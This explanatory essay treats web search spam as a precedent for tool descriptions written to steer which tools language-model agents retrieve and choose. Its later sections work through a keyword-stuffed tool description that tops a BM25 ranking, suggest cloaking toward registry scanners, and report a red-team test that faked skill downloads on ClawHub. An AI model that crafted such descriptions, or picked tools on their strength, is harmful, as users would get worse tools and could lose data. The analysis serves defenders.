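# Search engine spam as a precedent for tool descriptions crafted to steer AI agents' choice of tools

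## How search engines rank pages and how agents pick tools

Search engine spam, or web spam, is the practice of building web pages so that a search engine ranks them higher than their content deserves. The usual motive is money, since a higher ranking brings more visitors. In 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist at the search engine AltaVista, named the study of such manipulation "adversarial information retrieval".

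Like search engines, language-model agents select among options using text written by parties with an interest in the result. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's request step by step, calling outside software such as a calendar, a database or a weather service when needed. Each such piece of software is a tool, and many tools come from providers the user has never heard of. The agent's information about a tool comes mainly from its name and its tool description, a short text in which the provider explains what the tool does. A provider who wants more calls can rewrite this text, as owners of web pages did with theirs in the 1990s.

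### One query through a search engine

By the time someone types "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" into a search engine, the engine has already done most of its work. Google's guide for site owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. The web has no central register of pages, so crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) find new ones by following links from known pages or by using lists that site owners submit. To index the pages, the engine analyses each one's text, title and image labels, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the result in a large database called the index. For plain text, the core of an index is a list, for every word, of the pages that contain it, so the engine can find every page with "rain" and "Lisbon" without reading the web again. Google doesn't guarantee any page a place in the index,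 and it gives low quality as one reason for leaving some out.

When serving results, the engine scores the matching pages and sorts them. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, and that it takes no payment for a higher rank. Some factors come from the page's own text and others from outside it, such as the links that PageRank, Google's original popularity score, counted as votes. The user then reads a list of titles and extracts and clicks on one. If the site is useless, the user goes back and tries the next.

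### Where an agent's tools come from

Many third-party tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the standard's main development kits at close to half a billion a month. A provider runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters it accepts. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location". The agent's software asks the server for its list of tools. The language model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the software then calls the tool. Names need to be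 unique only within one server, so rival providers can each publish a tool named `get_weather`.

Tool registries are public catalogues where third parties publish tools or skills. They supply agents with tools roughly as a crawler supplies a search engine with pages, except that providers submit the entries themselves. The Model Context Protocol's official registry, *The MCP Registry*, centrally stores metadata that server creators publish about their own servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, harvested the whole registry in August 2026 and found no tool definition in any of its 72,606 version records. The registry describes each server, but an agent gets the descriptions of individual tools from the server itself after connecting to it. Commercial and community marketplaces list far more servers. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure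 and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, merged the listings of 17 marketplaces and extracted the tools from the servers' source code.

An agent skill is a folder of instructions and files, headed by a file called SKILL.md. At startup the agent sees only about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each skill, according to *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and it opens the rest when the skill looks relevant. Skill catalogues have grown fast. The marketplace ClawHub offered 64,000 skills in May 2026, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026). Six months later, *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the figure above 85,000 and listed two larger catalogues.

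| Catalogue | What the figure counts | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | servers | 21,643 | August 2026 | Kraishan |
| 17 MCP marketplaces, merged | distinct servers | 124,267 | October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| The same servers | tools | 1,328,233 | October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| ClawHub | skills | over 85,000 | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
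| SkillNet | skills | over 500,000 | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | SKILL.md files | over 4 million | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |

These figures overstate what an agent could use. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a test of 400 servers drawn from a later census of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed a first connection, and 37.5% never started.

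Even so, many tools do the same job. Tang and colleagues sorted the tools into 58,915 capabilities, such as sending an email through Gmail, which 18 tools do. Of the tools they could place, 98.5% had at least one rival for the same job and 74.1% had at least 20. Those shares are probably a little high, because a language model that checked pairs of these rivals judged only 85% of the pairs comparable. Rival tools also seem to have different descriptions. Among the 2,766 tools on the servers that ran in the random draw, no two providers had near-identical descriptions, though a sample of 195 servers would include few direct rivals. If many tools do the same job and their descriptions differ, the wording could have a large effect on which one an agent picks.

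### Why large catalogues need a short list

When an agent has only a handful of tools, its software can give the model every description. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation of a search function for its Claude models, recommends this for catalogues of fewer than ten tools. In larger catalogues, the descriptions take up many tokens before the model has done any work, about 55,000 for a typical setup of five business servers. The model also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

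At marketplace scale, there are too many skills to put them all in an agent's prompt. In *Toollery* (2026), Tian and Guan put the tokens needed to include some 79,000 skills at 43.1 million per request, compared with 27,700 for the ten best matches. Including every skill may not help even when they all fit. When Yang and colleagues loaded a whole collection of 192 skills into an agent's prompt, token use rose by 59% and the agent's results were the same as with no skills.

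Large systems therefore work in two steps, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write down formally. Let *q* be the request and *D* the set of tool documents. The retrieval stage scores every document *d* in *D* against *q* and keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones, the top-k:

D_k = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(q, d)

The selection stage gives *q* and this short list to the language model *E*, which returns one tool, *d\**:

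E(q, D_k) = d\*

The agent cannot pick a tool outside *D_k* in that round, however good the tool is. On a large tool benchmark in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), about 70% of the system's misses occurred because the right tool was not among the 15 that the retrieval stage passed on.

Retrieval can also happen at two stages. A marketplace search helps determine which tools get installed, and a search among the installed tools then determines which ones the model sees for a given request. Anthropic's function performs the second search, over a catalogue of up to 10,000 deferred tools that the developer has assembled, so a provider's tool must be in that catalogue before its description can affect the results.

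### One request through an agent

The table lists five competing weather tools that the agent could use to answer the earlier Lisbon question. The first is the example from the MCP specification, and the other four are invented. The last two columns concern embedding retrieval, explained below.

| Tool | Description | Toy vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | Get current weather information for a location | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0.60 |
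| `city_forecast` | Seven-day forecast for any city: temperature, rain and wind | (1, 2, 2, 0) | 0.89 |
| `rain_radar` | Shows where rain is falling now and over the next two hours | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.75 |
| `meteo_daily` | Daily outlook of precipitation and temperature by place name | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 0.82 |
| `sky_helper` | Answers weather questions | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0.30 |

Keyword retrieval scores a text by the query words it contains. BM25, the standard keyword score, also gives more weight to rare words and limits the reward for repeating a word. The useful words in the question are "rain", "Lisbon" and "tomorrow". `rain_radar` ranks first because it has "rain" in both its name and its description, `city_forecast` has it once, and the other three tools score zero. `rain_radar` is a bad choice for a question about tomorrow because it covers only the next two hours.

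The model often writes the search query itself. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model searches the catalogue for "weather". On the five tools above, that search returns `get_weather` and `sky_helper` but misses the only two that describe a daily forecast. The provider of `city_forecast` would fix a real fault by adding the word "weather", and Anthropic advises tool authors to use keywords that match how users describe their tasks.

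Embedding retrieval gets round the dependence on exact words. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The model in *SkillSeek* produces 768 numbers for each text. The toy vectors in the table have four, standing for rain, the future, places and general help; the numbers in a real embedding have no such readable labels. On this scale the question is (2, 2, 1, 0). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

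cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths means that only direction affects the result. For `city_forecast` that gives (2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2 + 0×0) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the two have nothing in common. With *k* = 3, the short list is `city_forecast`, `meteo_daily` and `rain_radar`. `meteo_daily` makes the list although it shares no word with the question, because "precipitation" lies close to "rain".

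An embedding model encodes each description separately, before any question arrives, so the search is fast but a little imprecise. A learned ranker can correct some of the errors. The common type, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one description together and scores the pair. It must run once for every pair, so engineers apply it only to the best candidates from the first search. *SkillSeek* retrieves the 20 skills with the highest cosine similarity, re-ranks them, and keeps the top five. In the weather example, a cross-encoder could rank `rain_radar` lower because "the next two hours" rules out tomorrow.

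Keyword matching dates from early web search, but agents still use it to find tools. Both built-in variants of Anthropic's tool search match text, one with BM25 and one with search patterns, and tool search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents. When Yang and colleagues had agents search 34,000 marketplace skills, one agent scored 0.420 with plain BM25 and 0.409 or 0.442 with embeddings plus a re-ranker, depending on the re-ranker. They ran each setting once and regard the differences as noise. The ClawHub-style marketplace ranking that Saha and colleagues studied adds together a word score, a vector score and a bonus for downloads.

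The language model then chooses a tool. In the layout that Shi and colleagues describe, the prompt begins with an instruction and the user's question, then lists the names and descriptions of the *k* tools, and ends by telling the model to output exactly one name. In this example, the model picks `city_forecast`, fills in "Lisbon" as the city, receives a forecast, and uses it to write its answer. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. This is a weaker check than the one a searcher has, because someone who approves `city_forecast` has usually not seen the other four tools, and a plausible wrong answer gives them no reason to look at the others.

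### The seller writes the text

In both systems, the party that gains from a high rank writes the text that the system scores. A search engine can compare that text with outside evidence, such as links. The basic agent pipeline has little other evidence. Shi and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that tool selection relies primarily on the tool's name and description. The retrieval step scores these few lines, and the model then reads the same lines as part of its prompt.

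Honest improvement and manipulation can begin with the same edit. Adding "weather" to `city_forecast` helps everyone. If the provider of `sky_helper` had promised a seven-day forecast that the tool cannot deliver, `sky_helper` would be a crafted tool, meaning one whose name or description is written to get it retrieved or used more than its function warrants.

An attacker may want a tool to be retrieved, to be chosen, or to do harm once the agent calls it. A description full of the right words can get a tool retrieved, but the agent may still choose a rival with a clearer description, and a persuasive description has no effect if the tool is never retrieved. Saha and colleagues test these steps separately for skills and add an earlier one, the vetting that some registries do before they publish a skill. Shi and colleagues worry about selection because it can lead to harm after the call, such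 as theft of the user's data, but a seller with a working product and a fee per call has enough reason to want its tool retrieved and chosen. Web spam is a precedent for these first two goals, while malicious software packages are a closer precedent for the third.

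## Keyword stuffing and scores based on matching words

In the mid-1990s, search engines retrieved web pages based on the words on the page. Google (2009) described the engines of about a decade earlier as judging pages only by their content, without outside evidence such as links. A publisher who could guess people's search terms could therefore write a page to match them.

### Word counts and the keywords tag

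*Spam* (2008), a page from a textbook on web search, uses the query "maui golf real estate" as an example. Someone who types this probably wants to buy property, so sellers have a strong reason to appear near the top of the results. If the engine scores pages by how often they contain the query's words, a seller can rank highly by repeating the phrase many times.

The basic score behind such engines is TFIDF, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, write for a page *p* and a query *q* as:

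TFIDF(p, q) = the sum, over every word t that p and q share, of TF(t) × IDF(t)

TF, the term frequency, is the share of the page's words that are *t*. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that few pages contain. In their example, "apple" makes up 6 of a text's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It appears in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, so its IDF is 10, and it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the score. If the publisher replaces six of the other words with "apple", its contribution rises to 4. Publishers have no real control over how rare a word is across the web, but they can repeat a word to score higher on one query, or add different words to score at least something on many queries.

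Some engines also read the keywords tag, a list of words in a page's code that browsers do not display. According to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag* (2002), Infoseek and AltaVista began using it in early 1996, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major engines did. Publishers filled the tag with misleading and repeated words. Google gives the example of a businessman who puts a competitor's company name in his own tag. Lycos stopped reading the tag in 1998. AltaVista stopped in July 2002, and its director of internet search said repetition and spam had made the tag an unreliable sign of what a page contained. Google never used it. That left Inktomi as the only major engine that still did, where it was one factor among many and never had much weight.

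Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to the META Tag?* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that because suppliers compete for customers, some will lie in the labels they write for their own goods.

### Boosting and hiding

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count as spam any deliberate attempt to raise a page's score above what "the page's true value" justifies. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) describes an older test, proposed by Perkins in 2001, that counts as legitimate anything a publisher would still do if search engines did not exist. The older test makes some sense for web pages, which have human readers, but is useless for tool descriptions, which providers write mainly for models to read. The test based on true value works for both.

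The taxonomy separates boosting, which raises a page's score, from hiding, which keeps people from noticing the boosting. Boosting can use links, but the techniques below use only words.

| Technique | What the publisher does | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats one or a few chosen words | A small number of target queries |
| Dumping | Adds a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary | Many queries, especially those with rare words |
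| Weaving | Copies a real text, such as a news article, and inserts spam words at random points | Rare topics, or hiding repetition from filters |
| Phrase stitching | Glues together sentences from different sources | Queries on any of the original topics |

Spammers can put keywords in a page's body, title, keywords tag or web address, or in the clickable text of links that point to the page. Titles were attractive because engines gave more weight to matches there.

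Repeated words annoy human visitors, so publishers hid them. The simplest way was to print them in the background colour, such as white on white. The search engine still read the words in the page's code and indexed them.

Cloaking shows the crawler a different page from the one that users see. The web server can check the network address of the program requesting a page, or the name the program gives for itself. If either belongs to a search engine's crawler, the server sends a page full of keywords. Otherwise, it sends the page meant for customers. A doorway page has text chosen to rank for particular queries, and it forwards the visitor to another page as soon as it loads. Publishers often used a script to forward visitors, because crawlers of the time did not run scripts and so read only the doorway page.

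Reputable sites used such methods too. In 2006 Google temporarily removed BMW's German site from its index for using doorway pages, and Castillo and Davison mention the case to show that a high-quality site can also be spam. Most spam came from less prominent sites. Castillo and Davison cite estimates from 2005 that a spammer could expect a few dollars for a sale through Amazon or eBay and about $6 for a sale of Viagra. At those rates, and with few visitors buying anything, a spammer needed millions of page views and so had good reason to target as many queries as possible. From three samples taken in 2002 and 2003, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of the content on the web was spam.

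### How BM25 limits repetition

TFIDF in its simple form has no brake on repetition: each extra "apple" in a text of fixed length adds as much as the one before. BM25, the keyword score that some tool searches use today, does have one. For a query *q* and a document *d*, it is:

BM25(q, d) = the sum, over every query word t, of IDF(t) × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × B)

B = 1 − b + b × (dl / avdl)

IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

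Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document. *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word, so a rare word has a high IDF. The document's length is *dl* and the average length is *avdl*. The engineer sets *k1*, which controls how quickly further repetitions of the word lose their effect on the score, and *b*, which controls how strongly the document's length affects the score. Values of *k1* between 1.2 and 2 and of *b* between 0.5 and 0.8 usually work well.

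The limit on how much a repeated word can add to a document's score came from a statistical model of how people write, whose designers were not trying to stop spam. In the model, a document either is or isn't about a given word, and each occurrence makes it more certain that it is. That certainty has a limit, so the word's contribution to the score does too.

Take *k1* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, and a page of average length, so that *B* = 1. The term-frequency factor, which multiplies the IDF, is then 2.2 × tf / (tf + 1.2):

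| Occurrences of the word | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2.15 |
| No limit | approaches 2.20 |

The first five occurrences account for most of the factor's value. The next 45 add only 0.38 in total, and repetition can never raise the factor above 2.2.

*B* reduces the factor for long documents. The designers made this correction partial because a long text may be padded or may cover more material. With *b* = 1 the formula would treat all extra length as padding, and with *b* = 0 it would ignore length.

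### Why covering more words still pays

BM25 limits how much one word can add to a page's score, but it adds up the contributions of different words. Suppose a query has three words with the same IDF, and two pages are of average length. A page that contains each word once scores 3.00 times that IDF. A page that contains only one of the words scores less than 2.2 times that IDF, however often it repeats the word. A publisher who wants to rank higher under BM25 should therefore add different words that people might search for instead of repeating the same ones.

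The length correction penalizes this, though not much. In a large collection from 2004, described below, the average English page had 429 words. If a publisher adds 200 different keywords to a page of that length, *B* rises to 1.35, and the factor for a word that occurs once falls from 1.00 to 0.84. The page loses 16% of its score on the words it already had, but it can now match queries on 200 new ones.

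Dumping a whole dictionary into a page lowers its score far more. On a page of 100,000 words, the factor for a single occurrence is about 0.01, so the page ranks below almost any other page that contains the query's words. But there may be no other page that contains a very rare word, and then even a tiny score puts the dictionary first. This fits the taxonomy's claim that dumping works best for obscure queries.

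A publisher can also avoid the length penalty by splitting the keywords over many short pages, each written for a few queries. BM25 scores each page separately and doesn't account for how many pages one owner has published. Repetition is therefore easier to counter than other keyword spam, which search engines could stop only by using signs of spam outside the relevance score.

### Finding stuffed pages by their text

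Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) ran the most detailed early test of such signs in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, labelled each by hand, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. The share on the web was probably higher, because MSN's crawler had already filtered out some spam.

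They then measured features of the text that a program can compute from one page at a time:

| Feature | Average page | Where spam was common |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 429 | More spam on longer pages, but under half at almost every length |
| Words in the title | 6 | Over half of pages with 24 or more |
| Average word length | 5 characters | Half of pages at 8 characters, all sampled pages at 10 |
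| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 70% of pages at 4.0 or more |
| Share of the 500 commonest English words that the page uses | 15% | Sharp rise at 75% or more |

Word length was a clue because some spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to match searches typed without the space. The compression ratio is the page's original size divided by its compressed size. Standard compression programs store a repeated passage as a pointer to the first copy, so a page with a lot of repetition has a high ratio.

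Other features were aimed at random text. Normal English is full of words like "the" and "of", and on an average page about 36% of the words came from the 200 commonest. Pages with far fewer were more likely to be spam, probably because a program had picked their words evenly from a dictionary. A spammer could get round this check by repeating a single common word, so the researchers also counted how many different common words a page used. They looked at word order as well, by splitting each page into its *k* overlapping runs of three words and computing:

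IndepLH = −(1/k) × the sum of log P(run) over all k runs

*P*(run) is how often that run occurs among all the runs in the collection. A page with a high score consists of unusual sequences, as random words do. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, and the researchers think the low scores came from pages that repeat themselves.

No single feature identified spam well enough alone. The best, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all pages, compared with 13.8% if every page were called legitimate. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree, a program that classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no tests of its features, such as whether its runs of words are rarer than some threshold. On pages held out from training, it found 82.1% of the spam, and 84.2% of the pages it flagged were spam. Combining the votes of ten trees, each trained with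 more weight on the earlier trees' mistakes, raised these figures to 86.2% and 91.1%. This version missed 327 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones.

The result is impressive for such crude features. But the people who made these pages had never seen the classifier, and a spammer who knew the features could have written shorter titles or copied ordinary English. A fluent page on a popular topic would have passed most of these checks.

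### Google's current rules on text spam

Google's current spam policies depend largely on a page's purpose. They define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers in an attempt to manipulate rankings. One example is repeating a phrase so often that it sounds unnatural, though BM25 already limits how much repetition raises a page's score. Another is adding a block of text that lists cities and regions so that the page ranks for searches naming them, which BM25 does little to counter. The policies also ban hidden text, except where it serves users, as in sections that open on a click or descriptions for screen readers.

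Google defines "doorway abuse" as creating sites or pages to rank for specific, similar queries when they lead users to intermediate pages less useful than the final destination. One of its examples is several domain names aimed at different cities that send visitors to one page. The definition covers splitting keywords across many pages, which no score for a single page can detect.

In March 2024, Google (2024) introduced a policy on "scaled content abuse", which applies when someone generates many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whatever the method. Examples include using generative AI to produce pages that add no value and stitching together content from other pages. The policy covers some spam that the older text features miss, because a language model can write thousands of fluent pages with normal word lengths and no repetition.

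A site that breaks these policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google detects violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. In May 2026 it changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it added no new rules. Google made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates* (2026).

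### A stuffed tool description

The same arithmetic applies to a tool search that uses BM25. Suppose the five weather tools from the previous section are in a catalogue of 10,000 tools, of which 100 mention "weather", 50 mention "rain", 20 mention "tomorrow" and 2 mention "Lisbon". The IDFs of these words are then 4.59, 5.28, 6.19 and 8.29. For simplicity, assume that every honest entry has the average length of ten words.

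The provider of `sky_helper` now replaces its description, "Answers weather questions", with a list of 40 words. The list has "weather", "rain" and "tomorrow" once each, followed by the names of cities, including Lisbon. It is four times the average length, so the factor for each of these words is 0.45. The table gives the BM25 scores for the user's full question, without small words such as "will" and "in", and for the one-word search "weather".

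| Tool | "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" | "weather" |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | 0 | 6.31 |
| `city_forecast` | 5.28 | 0 |
| `rain_radar` | 7.26 | 0 |
| `meteo_daily` | 0 | 0 |
| `sky_helper`, original | 0 | 4.59 |
| `sky_helper`, stuffed | 8.87 | 2.06 |

On the full question, the stuffed tool goes from no match to first place, although it forecasts no better than before. "Lisbon" is so rare in the catalogue that it adds 3.72 points even after the length penalty, more than either "rain" or "tomorrow". Without "Lisbon", the stuffed tool would score 5.15 and rank below both `rain_radar` and `city_forecast`.

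The one-word search gives the opposite result because the long list more than halves the tool's score on its most important word. Stuffing works best when the agent searches with the user's detailed request, and it can backfire when the model first reduces the request to a general term. A provider could cover both cases by publishing the tool twice, once with the short description and once with the list, which is close to what a doorway page does.

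Tool descriptions also resemble the old keywords tag because the agent's user seldom sees them. Search engines could stop reading the tag because they still had the page itself, but a tool search that ignored descriptions would have little left to match except names. Providers might also be able to imitate cloaking. An agent gets a tool's description from the provider's own server, and a server that can recognise a registry's scanner could send it a cleaner description than it sends to agents.

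The features used to detect keyword stuffing in web pages would need to be redesigned for texts as short as tool descriptions. Compression detects repetition, and a list of different cities has none. In Ntoulas and colleagues' collection, 4.8% of pages grew when compressed, mostly because they were very short. A check for missing common words such as "the" and "of" would still flag the city list, but it would also flag the honest description "Answers weather questions".

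## Link farms and faked download counts

Checks on a page's own text miss fluent spam. By the late 1990s, search engines had begun to look for evidence from people other than the page's owner, such as links. A link sends readers away to someone else's page, so the person who adds it probably thinks that page is worth a visit. Google also treated a link's clickable words as a description of the page it led to, which gave many pages a second description written by someone else.

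Several registries of agent tools similarly display how many people have downloaded a tool or marked it as a favourite, or use those counts to score it. Both kinds of evidence are useful only while they are hard for a seller to produce.

### PageRank and its free base score

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described Google's link score, PageRank. It models a surfer who wanders the web at random. With probability *c*, usually set at 0.85, the surfer follows one of the links on the current page. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from all *N* pages on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of the time that the surfer spends on it:

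PR(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × the sum, over every page q that links to p, of PR(q)/L(q)

Here *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others passes less to each. Since every score depends on other scores, the engine starts with the same score for every page and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change.

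The first term, (1 − c)/N, comes from the random jumps, and every page gets it just for being in the index. It is tiny for a single page, but a spammer who owns a thousand pages can use a link farm to collect it a thousand times.

### What a link farm gains

Let *u* stand for (1 − c)/N, the score of a page that nobody links to. A spammer builds *k* pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back to all *k*. Nobody outside the farm links to it. If *t* is the target's score and *b* the score of each of the other pages, the PageRank formula gives:

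b = u + c × t/k

t = u + c × k × b

Putting the first line into the second gives t = u + cku + c²t, and therefore:

t = u × (1 + ck) / (1 − c²)

With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, this is 851 / 0.2775, or about 3,070 times the score of a page with no inlinks. The table also gives the result for a target that links out of the farm and gets back none of the score it passes on.

| Pages in the farm | Target's score without links back, in units of *u* | With links back |
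|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 34 |
| 100 | 86 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 851 | 3,067 |
| 10,000 | 8,501 | 30,634 |

Linking from the target back to the pages that boost it multiplies its score by 1 / (1 − c²), or 3.6 when c, the chance that the surfer follows a link, is 0.85. The score rises because a surfer who follows a link from the target lands on a page whose only link leads back to it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the spammer's own links gives the target a higher score.

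The farm's links redistribute PageRank among its pages without adding to the total. An average page on the web has a PageRank of 1/N, which is 6.67*u*, and the farm's 1,001 pages together hold exactly 1,001 times that. The target ends up with 46% of this total, or 460 times the PageRank of an average page. Doubling the farm doubles the target's score, with no limit like the one BM25 puts on a repeated word. How far this moved a page in the results depended on how much weight Google gave PageRank, which it did not publish. A program could write the pages, but the spammer also had to get the search engine to crawl and index them.

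### Buying links and leaving them in comments

A link from a reputable page saves a lot of farm building. If outside pages pass a score of λ to the target, the formula becomes:

t = (λ + u × (1 + ck)) / (1 − c²)

If a popular blog post has a score of 10,000*u* and 50 links, each link passes on 0.85 × 10,000*u* / 50 = 170*u*. The farm's links back to the target page raise that to 613*u*, so a single link in a comment on the post is worth the same as 200 pages in the farm.

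Spammers got such links by writing programs that posted comments on blogs, guest books and wikis, each with a link to the target. The owners of these sites hadn't chosen to link to the target and often didn't notice the links. Other spammers bought links. Page, Brin and colleagues had foreseen this in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1999) and thought the cost of buying links on important sites would keep the practice under control.

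*The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (Segal, 2011), an article in The New York Times, reported that the American department store J. C. Penney had ranked first for months in searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". An expert hired by the newspaper found about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated sites, that linked to Penney's site with phrases such as "casual dresses". The links were publicly visible, yet they had worked through the Christmas season. Penney said it had not authorised them. After the newspaper told Google, the store fell within two hours from first to 71st place in searches for one kind of luggage.

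### TrustRank, nofollow and Penguin

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed one answer in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People first check a small set of reputable sites by hand. The program then computes PageRank with one change: the surfer's random jumps land only on these trusted seeds. For every page outside the seed set, *u* becomes zero, and the farm's formula shrinks to:

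t = λ / (1 − c²)

Under TrustRank, the target's score no longer depends on the number of pages in the farm. With no links from outside, λ is zero and so is the score. A link from a trusted site still gets the 3.6-fold boost, though, so TrustRank makes farms useless on their own and reputable links more valuable.

TrustRank assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones. The researchers tested it on AltaVista's 2003 index, grouped into about 31 million sites, using 178 seed sites. In a hand-checked sample, the groups with the highest TrustRank scores had almost no spam, while nearly a fifth of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. That is a strong result for so few seeds, but comment spam and paid links break the method's assumption. A low score is also ambiguous, since an honest new site that no trusted site has linked to looks the same as spam.

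In January 2005, Google addressed comment spam with nofollow, a label in a link's code that made its search engine give the link no credit. Yahoo and MSN Search also supported it, as did the makers of the main blogging programs, which could add it automatically to every link in a comment. Nofollow depends on site owners knowing which links they don't vouch for and being willing to label them. Bloggers plagued by spam meet both conditions, but site owners who sell links would lose their customers by labeling them.

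The nofollow label removed the ranking value of links in comments on any site that used it. But comment spam continued, because posting took almost no effort or money, some sites left their links unlabelled, and readers might still click. Honest links also lost their ranking value, as on the English Wikipedia, which has applied nofollow to all its outside links since 2007. In 2019 Google began to treat the label as a hint that it could ignore, and added separate labels for paid links and for links that users post.

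Google's Penguin update of April 2012 targeted the sites that benefited, lowering the ranking of those that Google believed were breaking its rules. Unnatural links were among the main signs. Google said the update noticeably affected about 3.1% of searches in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was heavier. These figures measure changes in search results, and Google gave no figure for how much the update reduced spam.

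Google's Penguin update had a larger effect on incentives. Google had usually just ignored the bought links it discovered, but now a business could lose its traffic because of them. This also meant that a competitor could try to harm a site by creating bad links to it. In October 2012, Google introduced a form where owners could list links they wanted it to ignore. Since a 2016 revision, Penguin has mostly discounted bad links instead of demoting the whole site, which reduces both the risk of sabotage and the penalty for buying links.

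### What a download is worth in a skill registry

Tool descriptions don't link to each other in a way that a registry could count as votes. Registries count users instead. ClawHub, the skill marketplace whose ranking came up earlier, serves OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can read mail, run programs and install new skills. Saha and colleagues wrote down a ClawHub-style score for a skill *s* and a query *q*, which they used to test whether text added to a skill could outweigh popularity:

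S(s, q) = keyword match + vector match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

From 3,000 randomly sampled skills, they estimated the average at 579 downloads. If the logarithm is natural, the last term gives these amounts:

| Downloads | Points added |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.26 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
| 4,000 | 0.66 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.11 |

Each tenfold increase in downloads adds about 0.18 points to the score, so the first 579 downloads add more than the next 19,000. By contrast, growing a link farm tenfold multiplies its target's score by ten.

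For the Lisbon question, if the vector match is the plain cosine and the keyword matches are equal, `city_forecast` has a cosine of 0.89 and an average number of downloads, for a total of 1.40. `rain_radar`, with a cosine of 0.75, needs about 3,500 downloads to overtake it. `get_weather` needs about 22,000, and `sky_helper`, which hardly matches the question, needs more than 900,000. If the counts are honest, the logarithm does a fair job of keeping a popular but irrelevant skill out of first place. But unlike BM25, it has no upper limit, which matters if a seller can fake a million downloads as easily as a thousand.

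The scale of the keyword match scores also matters. If the scores ranged from 2 to 9 points, as the BM25 scores did in the stuffed weather example, even 20,000 downloads would do little more than break ties. Tests on the live registry suggest that downloads had a larger effect.

### Two tests on ClawHub

Security researchers have twice faked downloads on ClawHub and reported the results. They ran the tests themselves, and the figures rely on their counts.

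Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, ran the first test in January 2026, when the assistant was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he published a skill named "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When used, the skill displayed a message saying, in effect, that a harmless attack had succeeded. O'Reilly told The Stack that he had pushed its download count past 4,000 with automated requests. The registry did not limit the rate of requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person, and its pages encouraged users to sort skills by popularity.

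Developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before he stopped the experiment. Neither account gives the number of real downloads, so it is hard to know how many people downloaded it because of the false count rather than the joke in its name or curiosity.

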